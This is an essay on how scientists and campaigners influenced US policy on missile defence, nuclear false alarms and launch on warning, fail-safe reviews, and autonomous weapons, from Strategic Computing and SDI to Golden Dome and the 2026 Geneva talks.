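Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility began in 1981 as an e-mail discussion among researchers in Palo Alto who were worried about computers and nuclear war. Its first big target was Strategic Computing, an AI programme that the Pentagon's research agency announced in 1983. The agency wanted a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage a battle. Its plan also cited missile defence as a case where people might have to rely almost completely on automated systems. The group's members replied that computers fail in situations their designers did not foresee, which are common in war, and that AI would not fix this. Jon Jacky made similar arguments about SDI in *The Atlantic* in June 1985, just before Parnas resigned. He collected his articles from those years in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*.

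The Pentagon went on to spend about $1 billion on Strategic Computing over ten years. It dropped the self-driving vehicle at the end of the 1980s. But the vehicle had performed badly and the agency's managers had changed their priorities, so the campaigners deserve little credit.

Two studies strengthened the case against SDI. In 1987 a group from the American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists, examined lasers and particle beams with access to classified data. It found that these weapons needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality, and that it would take a decade or more of research just to decide whether they could work. In 1988 analysts at the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's own advisory agency, examined the software and reached much the same conclusion as Parnas had three years earlier. They thought there was a significant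 probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war.

By then the Pentagon had turned from lasers to rocket interceptors for the first stage. This change is hard to credit to the physicists, because Eastport had already described rockets as the most practical early weapon in 1985, and the defense secretary was pressing for them before the physicists published. The physicists' text may still have had some influence before publication, since officials held it for months while checking it for secrets. In 1987 the military also settled for a first stage that would stop only part of a Soviet attack. A later design, Brilliant Pebbles, used small interceptors that could each find and chase a missile without central control. Eastport had recommended a similar approach, but the weapon scientists at Livermore had their own reasons for promoting the design.

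Annual spending on SDI rose from about $1.4 billion in fiscal year 1985 to more than $3.5 billion in 1988, even though Congress cut roughly a quarter to a third from several of Reagan's requests. The critics helped to hold the programme to research and gave legislators reasons to cut the requests, but they did not get the programme cancelled. The Clinton administration closed the SDI office in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

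Supporters of missile defence blame politics for the outcome. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that administrations and Congresses of both parties gave it inconsistent priority and funding. That is partly true, but the technical doubts were one reason for the inconsistency. The ABM Treaty was another obstacle. In 1985 the Reagan administration tried to reinterpret the treaty to allow tests of weapons in space, but Congress refused to fund tests that broke the traditional reading. The scientists who had argued for a treaty in the 1960s may therefore have restrained SDI more than those who criticised its software.

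### Golden Dome

The United States left the treaty in 2002 and now has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly to stop a small attack from North Korea. In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the attack the defences should stop. On 27 January 2025 Trump ordered a much larger system, soon called Golden Dome, which had to include interceptors in space that could hit missiles in their boost phase.

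A few weeks later, physicists published a revised edition of the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). Their warning had been available since the first edition in January 2022, well before Trump's order. They considered only an attack by North Korea, with either a single missile or ten fired together, and no multiple or manoeuvring warheads. Even so, they judged that the capabilities of current American systems were low and would probably remain so for the next 15 years. The United States had spent more than $400 billion on missile defence since 1957, in 2020 dollars, but in their view it had not produced a system that worked against realistic intercontinental threats.

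Decoys were still the main problem for interception in space. Hitting missiles earlier would avoid them, but the physicists found that there was rarely time. To protect Boston from the Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel North Korean missile, an interceptor would have to hit it within 145 seconds of launch. For a launch from the north-west of the country, they found no safe position on land, at sea or in the air from which even a very fast interceptor could do that, even if the crew took no time to decide whether to fire.

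Interceptors in orbit don't need a base nearby. But they keep moving and the Earth turns beneath them, so it would take many hundreds or even thousands to keep one in range of a single missile at all times. The Soviet launch area in the Eastport calculation was enormous, whereas North Korea could fire from one small area, with nearly all the interceptors out of range. Scientists at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, applied these findings to Trump's plan in *Golden Dome* and described North Korea as the "easiest" case.

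A defence against nuclear weapons also has to be almost perfect. In April 2024 Israel, the United States and their partners probably stopped 60% to 80% of the Iranian ballistic missiles that reached the defences, which was a success because the warheads were conventional. If a defence had a 90% chance of stopping each nuclear warhead, independently of the others, its chance of stopping all of ten warheads would be 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%, so at least one would probably get through.

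Supporters reply that technology has changed. Articles in the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025) argue that a comprehensive defence depends on political will and that space-based interceptors may now be practical. The physicists agree that interceptors have become lighter and cheaper to launch. But Stein, Lewis and Lair point out in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. Cheaper launches help only if they cut the cost of the defence faster than the enemy can add missiles or decoys.

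Congress has funded the programme anyway. In July 2025 it provided nearly $25 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. The 2026 defence spending bill included about $13.4 billion for Golden Dome, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on Golden Dome Funds*. The appropriators supported the programme's aims but complained that they lacked the information to oversee it, and demanded a spending plan and a test plan.

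For 2027 the Pentagon asked for only $398 million in ordinary funds and another $17.1 billion through reconciliation. The $17.1 billion was then dropped from a scaled-back bill that had stalled in the Senate. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, warned in August 2026 that without new money "there is no Golden Dome". In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $9.4 billion in ordinary funds to replace part of the $17.1 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The proposal is not yet law.

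The committee objected mainly to how the Pentagon had requested the money and to the uncertain price, and the senators want an independent estimate. The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office estimated that what Trump had ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion and calls the higher number a "myth". Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026) reports that David Mosher, who leads the budget office's national security work, says the programme office refused to meet his staff. He stands by the estimate as the cost of what the executive order called for, even if the Pentagon is building something else.

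Golden Dome's secrecy makes it much harder for outside experts to be useful. The Eastport report was unclassified, so in 1985 anyone could read the proposed design and argue with it. The Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome's attributes* reported that in December 2025 the Pentagon would not disclose even the number of interceptors, and that senior members of Congress said they knew little more. The programme's deputy director says its command-and-control software "passed with flying colors" in several tests, but the office has released few details. Parnas would want to know what the testers assumed about the enemy's decoys. The weapons in orbit, which physicists criticise most, are also unlikely to cause the kind of suburban protest that stopped Sentinel, because they would not be based near people's homes.

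Companies have much better access. Guetlein says he met more than 500 of them in the programme's first year, and 12 have contracts to work on space-based interceptors, according to Colorado Politics' *General charged with Golden Dome raises alarm over future funding* (2026). In August he warned an audience mostly from industry that the money might run out. Defense Daily's *Without Reconciliation, ‘There Is No Golden Dome Because There Is No Funding’* (2026) reports that he asked them to share their thoughts with their representatives in Congress.

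## False alarms, early warning and launch on warning

In the late 1970s American war planners gave the president an option to fire land-based missiles while a Soviet attack was still on its way, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Officials call this "launch under attack", and critics usually call it launch on warning. The president would have to rely on satellites, radars and computers, because no warhead would have landed yet. A coded lock would not prevent a mistaken launch, because the order would be genuine.

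In 1979 and 1980, U.S. warning computers gave several false alarms of Soviet attacks. The Pentagon admitted this, congressional investigators examined the failures, and engineers repaired the faults, but the United States kept the option to launch on warning.

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado received data from all the warning satellites and radars. It sent its analysis to Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre and a backup centre in Maryland. Those three also received some data directly from the sensors for detecting submarine-launched missiles, so their officers could compare the direct data with what NORAD sent.

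If something looked odd, the duty officers held a Missile Display Conference by telephone. A Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior officers, and a Missile Attack Conference included the president. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and another 78 about possible threats to North America in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Only four alarms in 1979 and the first half of 1980 led to a Threat Assessment Conference, and nobody had ever called a Missile Attack Conference.

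### The simulated attack and the bad chip

On 3 October 1979 a coastal radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine missile off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, an aide to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. In a memo published by the Archive, Odom described hearing NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the four or five minutes left. No second radar confirmed the track. The officer in charge decided against a higher-level conference partly because the predicted time of impact was passing.

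A much bigger false alarm followed on 9 November. NORAD was testing its computers with a simulated Soviet attack, and the simulation appeared on the live warning displays. Press reports said someone had loaded the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives much the same explanation. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

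The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a secret report to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, so they began the procedure for a mass raid. Within a minute, officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles either, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 approaching. A Threat Assessment Conference concluded in under six minutes that the attack was false. By then the military had launched ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard.

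Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any nuclear forces to a higher alert. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown's version is probably safer to rely on. Although he wanted to show that the system had worked, he was writing privately, within days, to a president who could check.

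The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on the Soviet Union, wrote that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Shulman considered the administration's reply to Brezhnev insulting.

A failing 46-cent chip caused the 1980 alarms. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other centres a message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began to put 2s in place of some of the zeros. On 28 May, a false report of 2,020 missiles appeared at SAC for six seconds, and one of 9,000 appeared briefly at the backup centre. Nobody raised an alert, though NORAD began to investigate.

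The fault returned on 3 June. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the night's events from declassified accounts. The accounts differ on some details, so the times are approximate.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later. |
| 02:27 | SAC sends its alert bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. |
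| 02:28 | NORAD says that no sensor has detected anything. |
| 02:29 | SAC's display has cleared. The crews shut down the engines but stay on board. |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles. |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles. |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a Missile Display Conference. |
| 02:40 | NORAD judges the information false. |
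| 02:49 | The duty officer moves up to a Threat Assessment Conference. |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 02:54 | NORAD gives its formal "no". |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert. |

According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts thought within minutes that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between centres. The senators accepted that the duty officer called the higher conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous. The higher conference itself set off preparations, including the flight in the Pacific, and nobody has explained why officers who disbelieved their screens needed it.

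NORAD's formal answer came 29 minutes after the first display, about as long as an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. Its informal answer took only three minutes, but the officers continued with their procedures. Podvig concludes that keeping a human in the loop guarantees very little if the human is following a checklist that assumes an attack could come at any moment.

The events of 6 June support him. NORAD had returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the fault, and it succeeded. SAC again sent its crews out to start their engines, and it kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the display conference ended.

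The most famous story from these months is hard to date. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The early-morning hour fits June better, but in June NORAD denied within three minutes that there was an attack, so it isn't clear why Brzezinski would have come so close to calling Carter.

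### Petrov's guess

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at the satellite control centre south of Moscow, filling in for a sick colleague. Relations between the two countries were very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board.

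Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, has reconstructed Petrov's reasoning, mostly from interviews. The computer gave the warning its highest grade of reliability, which made him suspicious because he didn't think the system could be that certain under the conditions. He had no confirmation from radar or telescopes, and he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles and more than one base. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) write in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* that he decided in less than five minutes and "largely on a guess". The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds for missile launches, and programmers rewrote the software to filter out such reflections, according to *Nuclear Near Miss*, from Johnson's Russia List.

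Petrov did well, but he probably did not save the world. At least three levels of command stood between him and any decision to act. Soviet plans also relied on retaliating after an attack had landed. If a warning had convinced leaders, they would at most have issued a preliminary command that prepared the forces to receive a launch order. The forces would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. The computers may also have sent the warning up the chain automatically, in which case Petrov was advising his superiors about an alarm they already had.

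Chatham House writes that the alarm "could very easily" have led to nuclear war, but this fits poorly with its own account of Soviet plans. The same alarm would be more dangerous in a country prepared to launch on warning. The Soviet Union was moving toward that policy during the 1980s, and the United States already had the option. The alarm did not influence the American debate at the time because the Soviet government kept it secret until the 1990s.

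### What the inquiries repaired

Within hours of the June alarms, Pentagon officials had arranged to keep a secure telephone line open between the command centres, as Brzezinski (1980) told Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. By 14 June Brown had received a third progress report, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980).

Hart and Goldwater's October report to the Senate Armed Services Committee described four main changes. NORAD changed the test message so it no longer looked like an attack report. It added software to check that outgoing messages matched the data that had gone into them. It also installed a display of its outgoing messages, which its own staff had previously been unable to see. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors before alerting the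 crews.

To prevent another false alarm like the one in November 1979, NORAD built a separate centre for testing software. It cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditors.

The two inquiries differed on the underlying cause. The senators blamed the rules for buying government computers, which applied to missile-warning systems in much the same way as to payroll systems, and wanted an exemption. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused the false alarms or delayed the modernisation of the computers. It blamed divided management and a 1970 order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force that NORAD use standard military computers, which were not designed for the job. GAO had been saying this since September 1978, more than a year before the simulated attack.

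In August 1981, three months after GAO's report, the Joint Chiefs dropped the requirement. The false alarms had probably made an old recommendation harder to ignore. But the standard computers were still running in 1985. That year, in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985), the head of GAO, told Congress that the replacements promised for 1987 would arrive in 1992 at the earliest and that false warnings "have not stopped". A House committee had asked the Pentagon for quarterly progress reports, and the Pentagon had answered that this was "a little much for us to do".

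Neither inquiry recommended changing when the United States might launch its missiles. Hart and Goldwater thought the country had never been close to nuclear war and that SAC had been prudent to start its engines. They also worried that if a real attack followed a burst of false data, confused officers might not recognise it in time. Bowsher was more worried about the events of 1979 and 1980, and said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", but his remedy was better computers and better management.

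Brown warned Carter that an unrelated fault might one day cause another false alarm, but said the people reading the data would prevent anything irreversible. This was a reasonable reading of what had just happened, and it meant war planners had no reason to change anything, although engineers had plenty to do.

### The case for de-alerting

Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer who had questioned the missile locks, argued instead that planning to launch under attack had weakened the older safeguard of waiting until it was certain that an attack was happening. He and others wanted de-alerting, which means changing weapons or procedures so that a launch takes longer.

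Much of their case is about time. Everything from the first satellite signal to the launch has to happen in the half-hour or less before the first warheads arrive. According to Gates, Brzezinski thought the president would have three to seven minutes of that time to decide. In November 1979, it took nearly six minutes just to establish that there was no attack.

A single fault can also spread to several sites. One faulty chip put false missiles on screens in Nebraska, Maryland and Washington, and one simulation reached several command centres at once. Other sensors exposed the error each time, but Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, points out that a false alarm could coincide with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, when officers would be readier to believe it. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that with enough errors, a bad combination will eventually occur.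 Blair wrote in the early 1990s that the warning system had kept failing after 1980, though without causing alerts.

In 1997 Blair and two Princeton researchers proposed practical ways to slow a missile launch. For example, technicians could open a safety switch in each silo, so that somebody would have to visit the silo before the missile could fly. This would delay a launch by several hours, so a president would have no reason to decide in six minutes. President George H. W. Bush had set a partial precedent in September 1991, when he took the bombers and 450 older missiles off alert.

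Defenders of the alert reply that the danger is exaggerated. According to an article responding to former defense secretary William Perry on Warrior Maven, a defence news site, two different kinds of sensor must confirm any attack. The article adds that the United States would consider launching under attack only in the least likely scenario, a massive strike on the country and its missile force, and does not depend on doing so. The two-sensor rule worked in 1979 and 1980 for the most important decisions, but it did not govern the first reaction, since SAC started its engines in response to a single display.

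The military's stronger argument is that the silos can't move and Russia knows where they are. If the missiles inside could not be launched before an attack landed, Russia might hope to destroy most of them. De-alerting could also start a race in a crisis. If both countries had disabled their missiles and one began to restore them, perhaps only as a precaution, the other would have to hurry to catch up. Whichever finished first could briefly strike an opponent that was not yet able to respond.

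These replies are slightly in tension. If the United States can ride out an attack, it loses little by giving up a quick launch. Defenders of the option can answer that it is useful even if no president ever means to use it, because an attacker has to assume that the silos may be empty when its warheads arrive. The disagreement then depends on the submarines. Those at sea would survive a surprise attack and carry far more than enough weapons to retaliate. Anyone who thinks this is sufficient to deter Russia can accept land-based missiles that take longer to launch and need not worry much about a race to re-alert them, but people who doubt that the submarines will always stay hidden, or that orders will always reach them, will want the land-based missiles ready.

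### What presidents decided

Politicians have often found Blair's argument attractive before taking office. George W. Bush said in 2000 that the United States should take as many weapons as possible off high alert, and Barack Obama made a similar promise in 2008. Obama's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review considered and rejected the idea, keeping nearly all the land-based missiles on alert because an adversary might attack before the United States had finished re-alerting. It did promise to invest in command systems to give the president more time to decide.

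In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its plans, since a surprise disarming attack was very unlikely, but he kept the capability. The Trump administration's 2018 review again rejected de-alerting, saying it would leave missiles in silos vulnerable and force a rush to put them back on alert in a crisis. Biden's 2022 review said the United States could still launch under attack but did not rely on doing so.

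The critics probably had some influence on the wording, since a president who asks for less reliance on launch under attack has accepted part of their argument. But none of these reviews took the Minuteman force off alert. Kimball wrote in 2019 that the United States and Russia could each still fire hundreds of warheads within minutes. Bush's 1991 decision shows that a president can stand down weapons quickly, though the Cold War was ending and the missiles he chose were already due for retirement.

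### From alert levels to fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group that former senator Sam Nunn founded with Ted Turner in 2001, has had more success in Congress with a smaller request. It campaigned for a fail-safe review, a formal check of nuclear weapons and their command systems for ways accident, error or intrusion could lead to use. The review does not change the alert posture, so a legislator can support it without taking a position on de-alerting.

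Nunn knew the subject well, having served on the Armed Services Committee when Hart and Goldwater reported to it in 1980. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had also provided a model to copy in December 1990, when he set up an independent fail-safe committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. In December 2021 the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2022 ordered a new independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and the systems connected to them. The act cited Kirkpatrick's committee and the newer threats from cyberattack, space and information warfare.

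This case meets the tests of influence better than de-alerting does. The campaign came before the law, Nunn was an obvious person to promote the idea, and Congress adopted roughly what the group wanted. Outsiders have a much harder time judging whether the review made anything safer, because the weaknesses it was meant to find are what the Pentagon has most reason to keep secret. In 1980, by contrast, the Senate could publish an unclassified account of the chip, the message format and the repairs.

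The Nuclear Threat Initiative now wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out reviews that also cover AI. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, which the group published on 17 September 2026, argues that a human in the loop is not enough if that person relies on AI-produced assessments. The group wants governments to find out where they already use AI, including in intelligence analysis and targeting. Older safety reviews assumed that engineers could test a system adequately and that it would behave largely as designed, and the group doubts that either assumption will hold for AI.

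AI could also reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reject false missile tracks by their speed, shape and altitude. AI might also notice a faulty sensor, but the sensors were working in both of the big American alarms. The November simulation was designed to look like a Soviet attack, so software that compares signals with known attacks might well have accepted it. In June the chip corrupted the message after NORAD's computers had finished their analysis.

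An independent reviewer could have found the weakness exposed in June 1980 beforehand by tracing one message from Colorado to a screen in Nebraska and asking who at NORAD could see it. With a machine learning system, the reviewer could still trace where the output goes, but might not be able to explain how the system reached it. Podvig raises the same problem for the officers on duty. In 1980, SAC could telephone NORAD and ask whether the missiles were real. That call would be much less useful if NORAD didn't know how its own system had produced the result on its screen.

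## The campaign against autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's directive

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further action by an operator, have not yet secured the treaty they have asked for. The Nuclear Threat Initiative did secure the review of nuclear safety that it requested from Congress.

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which urged governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them. Two days later, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its first general policy on autonomy in weapons. The timing alone does not show that the report prompted the directive.

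The report almost certainly didn't prompt the directive, which was signed two days later. Scharre (2023), who annotated a later version of the directive in *NOTEWORTHY* for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original in 2012. A working group can't write a policy, collect comments from the services and the lawyers, and get a deputy secretary's signature in two days. At most, the report could have hurried the signature. A 2011 Pentagon plan for unmanned systems had also promised that people would keep control of decisions to use force for the foreseeable future.

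Earlier critics have a better claim to have influenced the directive, because their warnings came early enough. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, warned in 2007 that armed robots would soon make their own decisions to kill, and in 2009 he and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. But the Pentagon also had its own reason to worry. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries running largely on automatic shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", a term that fits the Patriot accidents, whereas Sharkey worried mostly about civilians and the laws of war. He and his colleagues may have convinced officials that the Pentagon needed a public position on autonomy, but it seems to have developed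 that position itself.

### What the directive requires

The Pentagon's directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on a tank the pilot has picked out is semi-autonomous, however advanced its seeker, while a missile fired into a valley to search for any tank there is autonomous.

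An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of senior officials twice, before formal development starts and again before the forces receive it. Under the current version of the directive, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The Pentagon's head of research joins them for the first and its head of acquisition for the second. They have to check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that if it can't, it will stop or ask for instructions. Lawyers must also review the weapon.

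The developers must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Parnas thought this was impossible for missile defence software. Testing a single drone is a much smaller job, but the tester still has to guess how the enemy will try to confuse it.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against a sudden attack, such as a salvo of missiles. The second exemption has never covered weapons that select people as targets. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

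Nothing in this list is a ban. If the Army wanted a robot that hunted enemy soldiers on its own, the directive would require it to convince the reviewers, who could approve it. Many people believe otherwise. Horowitz, a political scientist who ran the Pentagon office responsible for revising the directive in 2023, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a human-in-the-loop rule that the directive doesn't contain. This mistake is convenient for the Pentagon because people who think a ban already exists have little reason to ask for one.

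The 2023 revision changed less than campaigners had hoped. It added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, set up a working group to support the senior reviewers, and exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships. It kept the phrase about human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to open the reviews to public scrutiny and limit the waivers. It also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has long taken part in armed drone strikes.

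The directive's requirement for human judgment may not last. Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a Pentagon AI memo of January 2026 had "apparently" removed it. The hedge is sensible, since a memo about adopting AI faster does not by itself cancel a directive. But President Trump also ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. By then the subject had become a public dispute, partly because the AI company Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Some members of Congress want to write the directive into law so that a later defense secretary can't simply drop it.

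### Judgment or control

Campaigners instead use the phrase "meaningful human control", which Article 36, a small British group, began to call for in 2013. The group is named after the article in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to check whether a new weapon is lawful.

The phrase "meaningful human control" let the campaign seek a ban on "killer robots" without having to define them. Every definition either covered weapons that navies had used for decades or missed the ones people feared. Article 36 asked instead what a person has to know and do in any attack, so that governments could prohibit any weapon that made that impossible.

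The directive may well allow a commander to send a drone to search a large area for six hours and destroy any air-defence radar it finds. The commander has chosen the area, the time and the type of target, and may have good reason to think that few civilians live there. American diplomats explained in Geneva in 2018 that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that a person can exercise judgment over the use of force without controlling the weapon by hand.

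Someone who insists on meaningful human control would also ask whether anybody would notice if the enemy parked a radar beside a hospital in the fifth hour of the flight, and whether anybody could call the drone back. They might accept the same drone if it flew for less time over a smaller area, because the commander's knowledge would still be current when it struck.

"Appropriate" and "meaningful" are both vague, which helped both sides. The United States can decide case by case how much judgment is "appropriate", while pacifists, lawyers and cautious governments could all demand "meaningful" control without first settling how much control they wanted. States that own or want these weapons tend to prefer the word "judgment", because a commander can exercise it before the launch and then let the weapon operate on its own. States that don't expect to have them prefer "control", because it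 sets a standard that others can hold an army to.

Meaningful human control and the directive's standard can be similar. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz tried to define meaningful human control, and concluded that it would involve people making informed decisions, knowing enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and using tested weapons that they have trained on. A careful officer following the directive might meet that definition, and the main dispute is over who would enforce it.

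### The case for a ban and the case against

*New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sets out what most supporters of a treaty want. They would prohibit autonomous weapons that by their nature work without meaningful human control or that target people. They would regulate all other autonomous weapons so that nobody could use them without that control.

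Campaigners object to autonomous weapons partly because they doubt that machines can judge targets competently. A soldier may see that a man with a rifle is a farmer, or that a wounded fighter is trying to surrender, but a sensor that matches shapes and movements can easily miss both. Even if a machine were right more often than a soldier, campaigners say, courts would struggle to punish anyone for its mistakes, because the programmer never saw the battlefield and the commander could not have predicted the error.

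Autonomous weapons also face a moral objection that better software can't resolve. In 2023, when a UN committee first voted on the subject, Egypt's representative argued that an algorithm must never fully control a decision to kill, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Opponents also worry that governments may go to war more readily if they risk fewer of their own soldiers, and that cheap autonomous weapons may reach militias and criminals.

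The military arguments for autonomous weapons include resistance to jamming and speed. An enemy who jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot defeats the drone unless it can finish the attack by itself, so both armies in Ukraine have worked on drones that can. A ship's crew can't approve each shot separately when many missiles arrive within seconds, so navies have let machines fire in such emergencies since the 1980s.

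In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy at the White House and the State Department, says the United States will probably need fully autonomous weapons at some point, so a flat refusal to have them is probably not "militarily viable". He gives this as the reason Washington has opposed a ban and written Directive 3000.09 instead. Officials also doubt that anyone could verify a ban. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a software update could remove a drone's need for human approval.

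Supporters of autonomy add that a machine doesn't panic or take revenge, so it might kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers. This is possible, but judging it requires test results that armies rarely publish. The argument also doesn't address Egypt's objection.

The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Few campaigners want to forbid a ship from shooting down missiles automatically, and the Pentagon's exemption for defensive weapons doesn't cover targeting people. A treaty that banned only weapons designed to hunt people would restrict the military much less than a general ban would. The jamming argument is harder to answer, because a drone that loses its link over a trench will usually be attacking soldiers. A treaty would also still be hard to verify, though governments have accepted other laws of war that inspectors can't check, such as the rule against shooting prisoners.

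### Geneva and New York

Campaigners quickly got the subject onto an international agenda. Human Rights Watch, Article 36, Sharkey's committee and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. By November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and the talks began in Geneva in May 2014. The convention, concluded in 1980, restricts weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive suffering. In 1995 its members had set a precedent for acting early by banning lasers designed to blind soldiers before such lasers came into general use.

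The campaign probably deserves much of the credit for this. Its warnings came first, and it's hard to see why diplomats would have discussed a weapon that hardly existed if nobody had pressed them. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, helped by calling for a moratorium that same spring.

But governments that disliked the idea risked little by talking. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains that the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. A formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017 and spent years discussing definitions and principles.

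In 2023 the members gave the group the clearer job of writing "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which supporters could read as a treaty and opponents as a list of good practices. The Dutch chair produced a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later the number had risen to 76. Of these, 70 were members of the convention, which made them a majority, but they could not decide anything on their own because decisions required consensus.

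The experts finished overnight on 4–5 September 2026. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that Washington wanted more flexibility on human judgment. The two countries got much of what they wanted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what was removed from the text, including references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable and explainable. The text still affirms that complying with international law takes human "control and judgment", a phrase that includes each side's preferred term.

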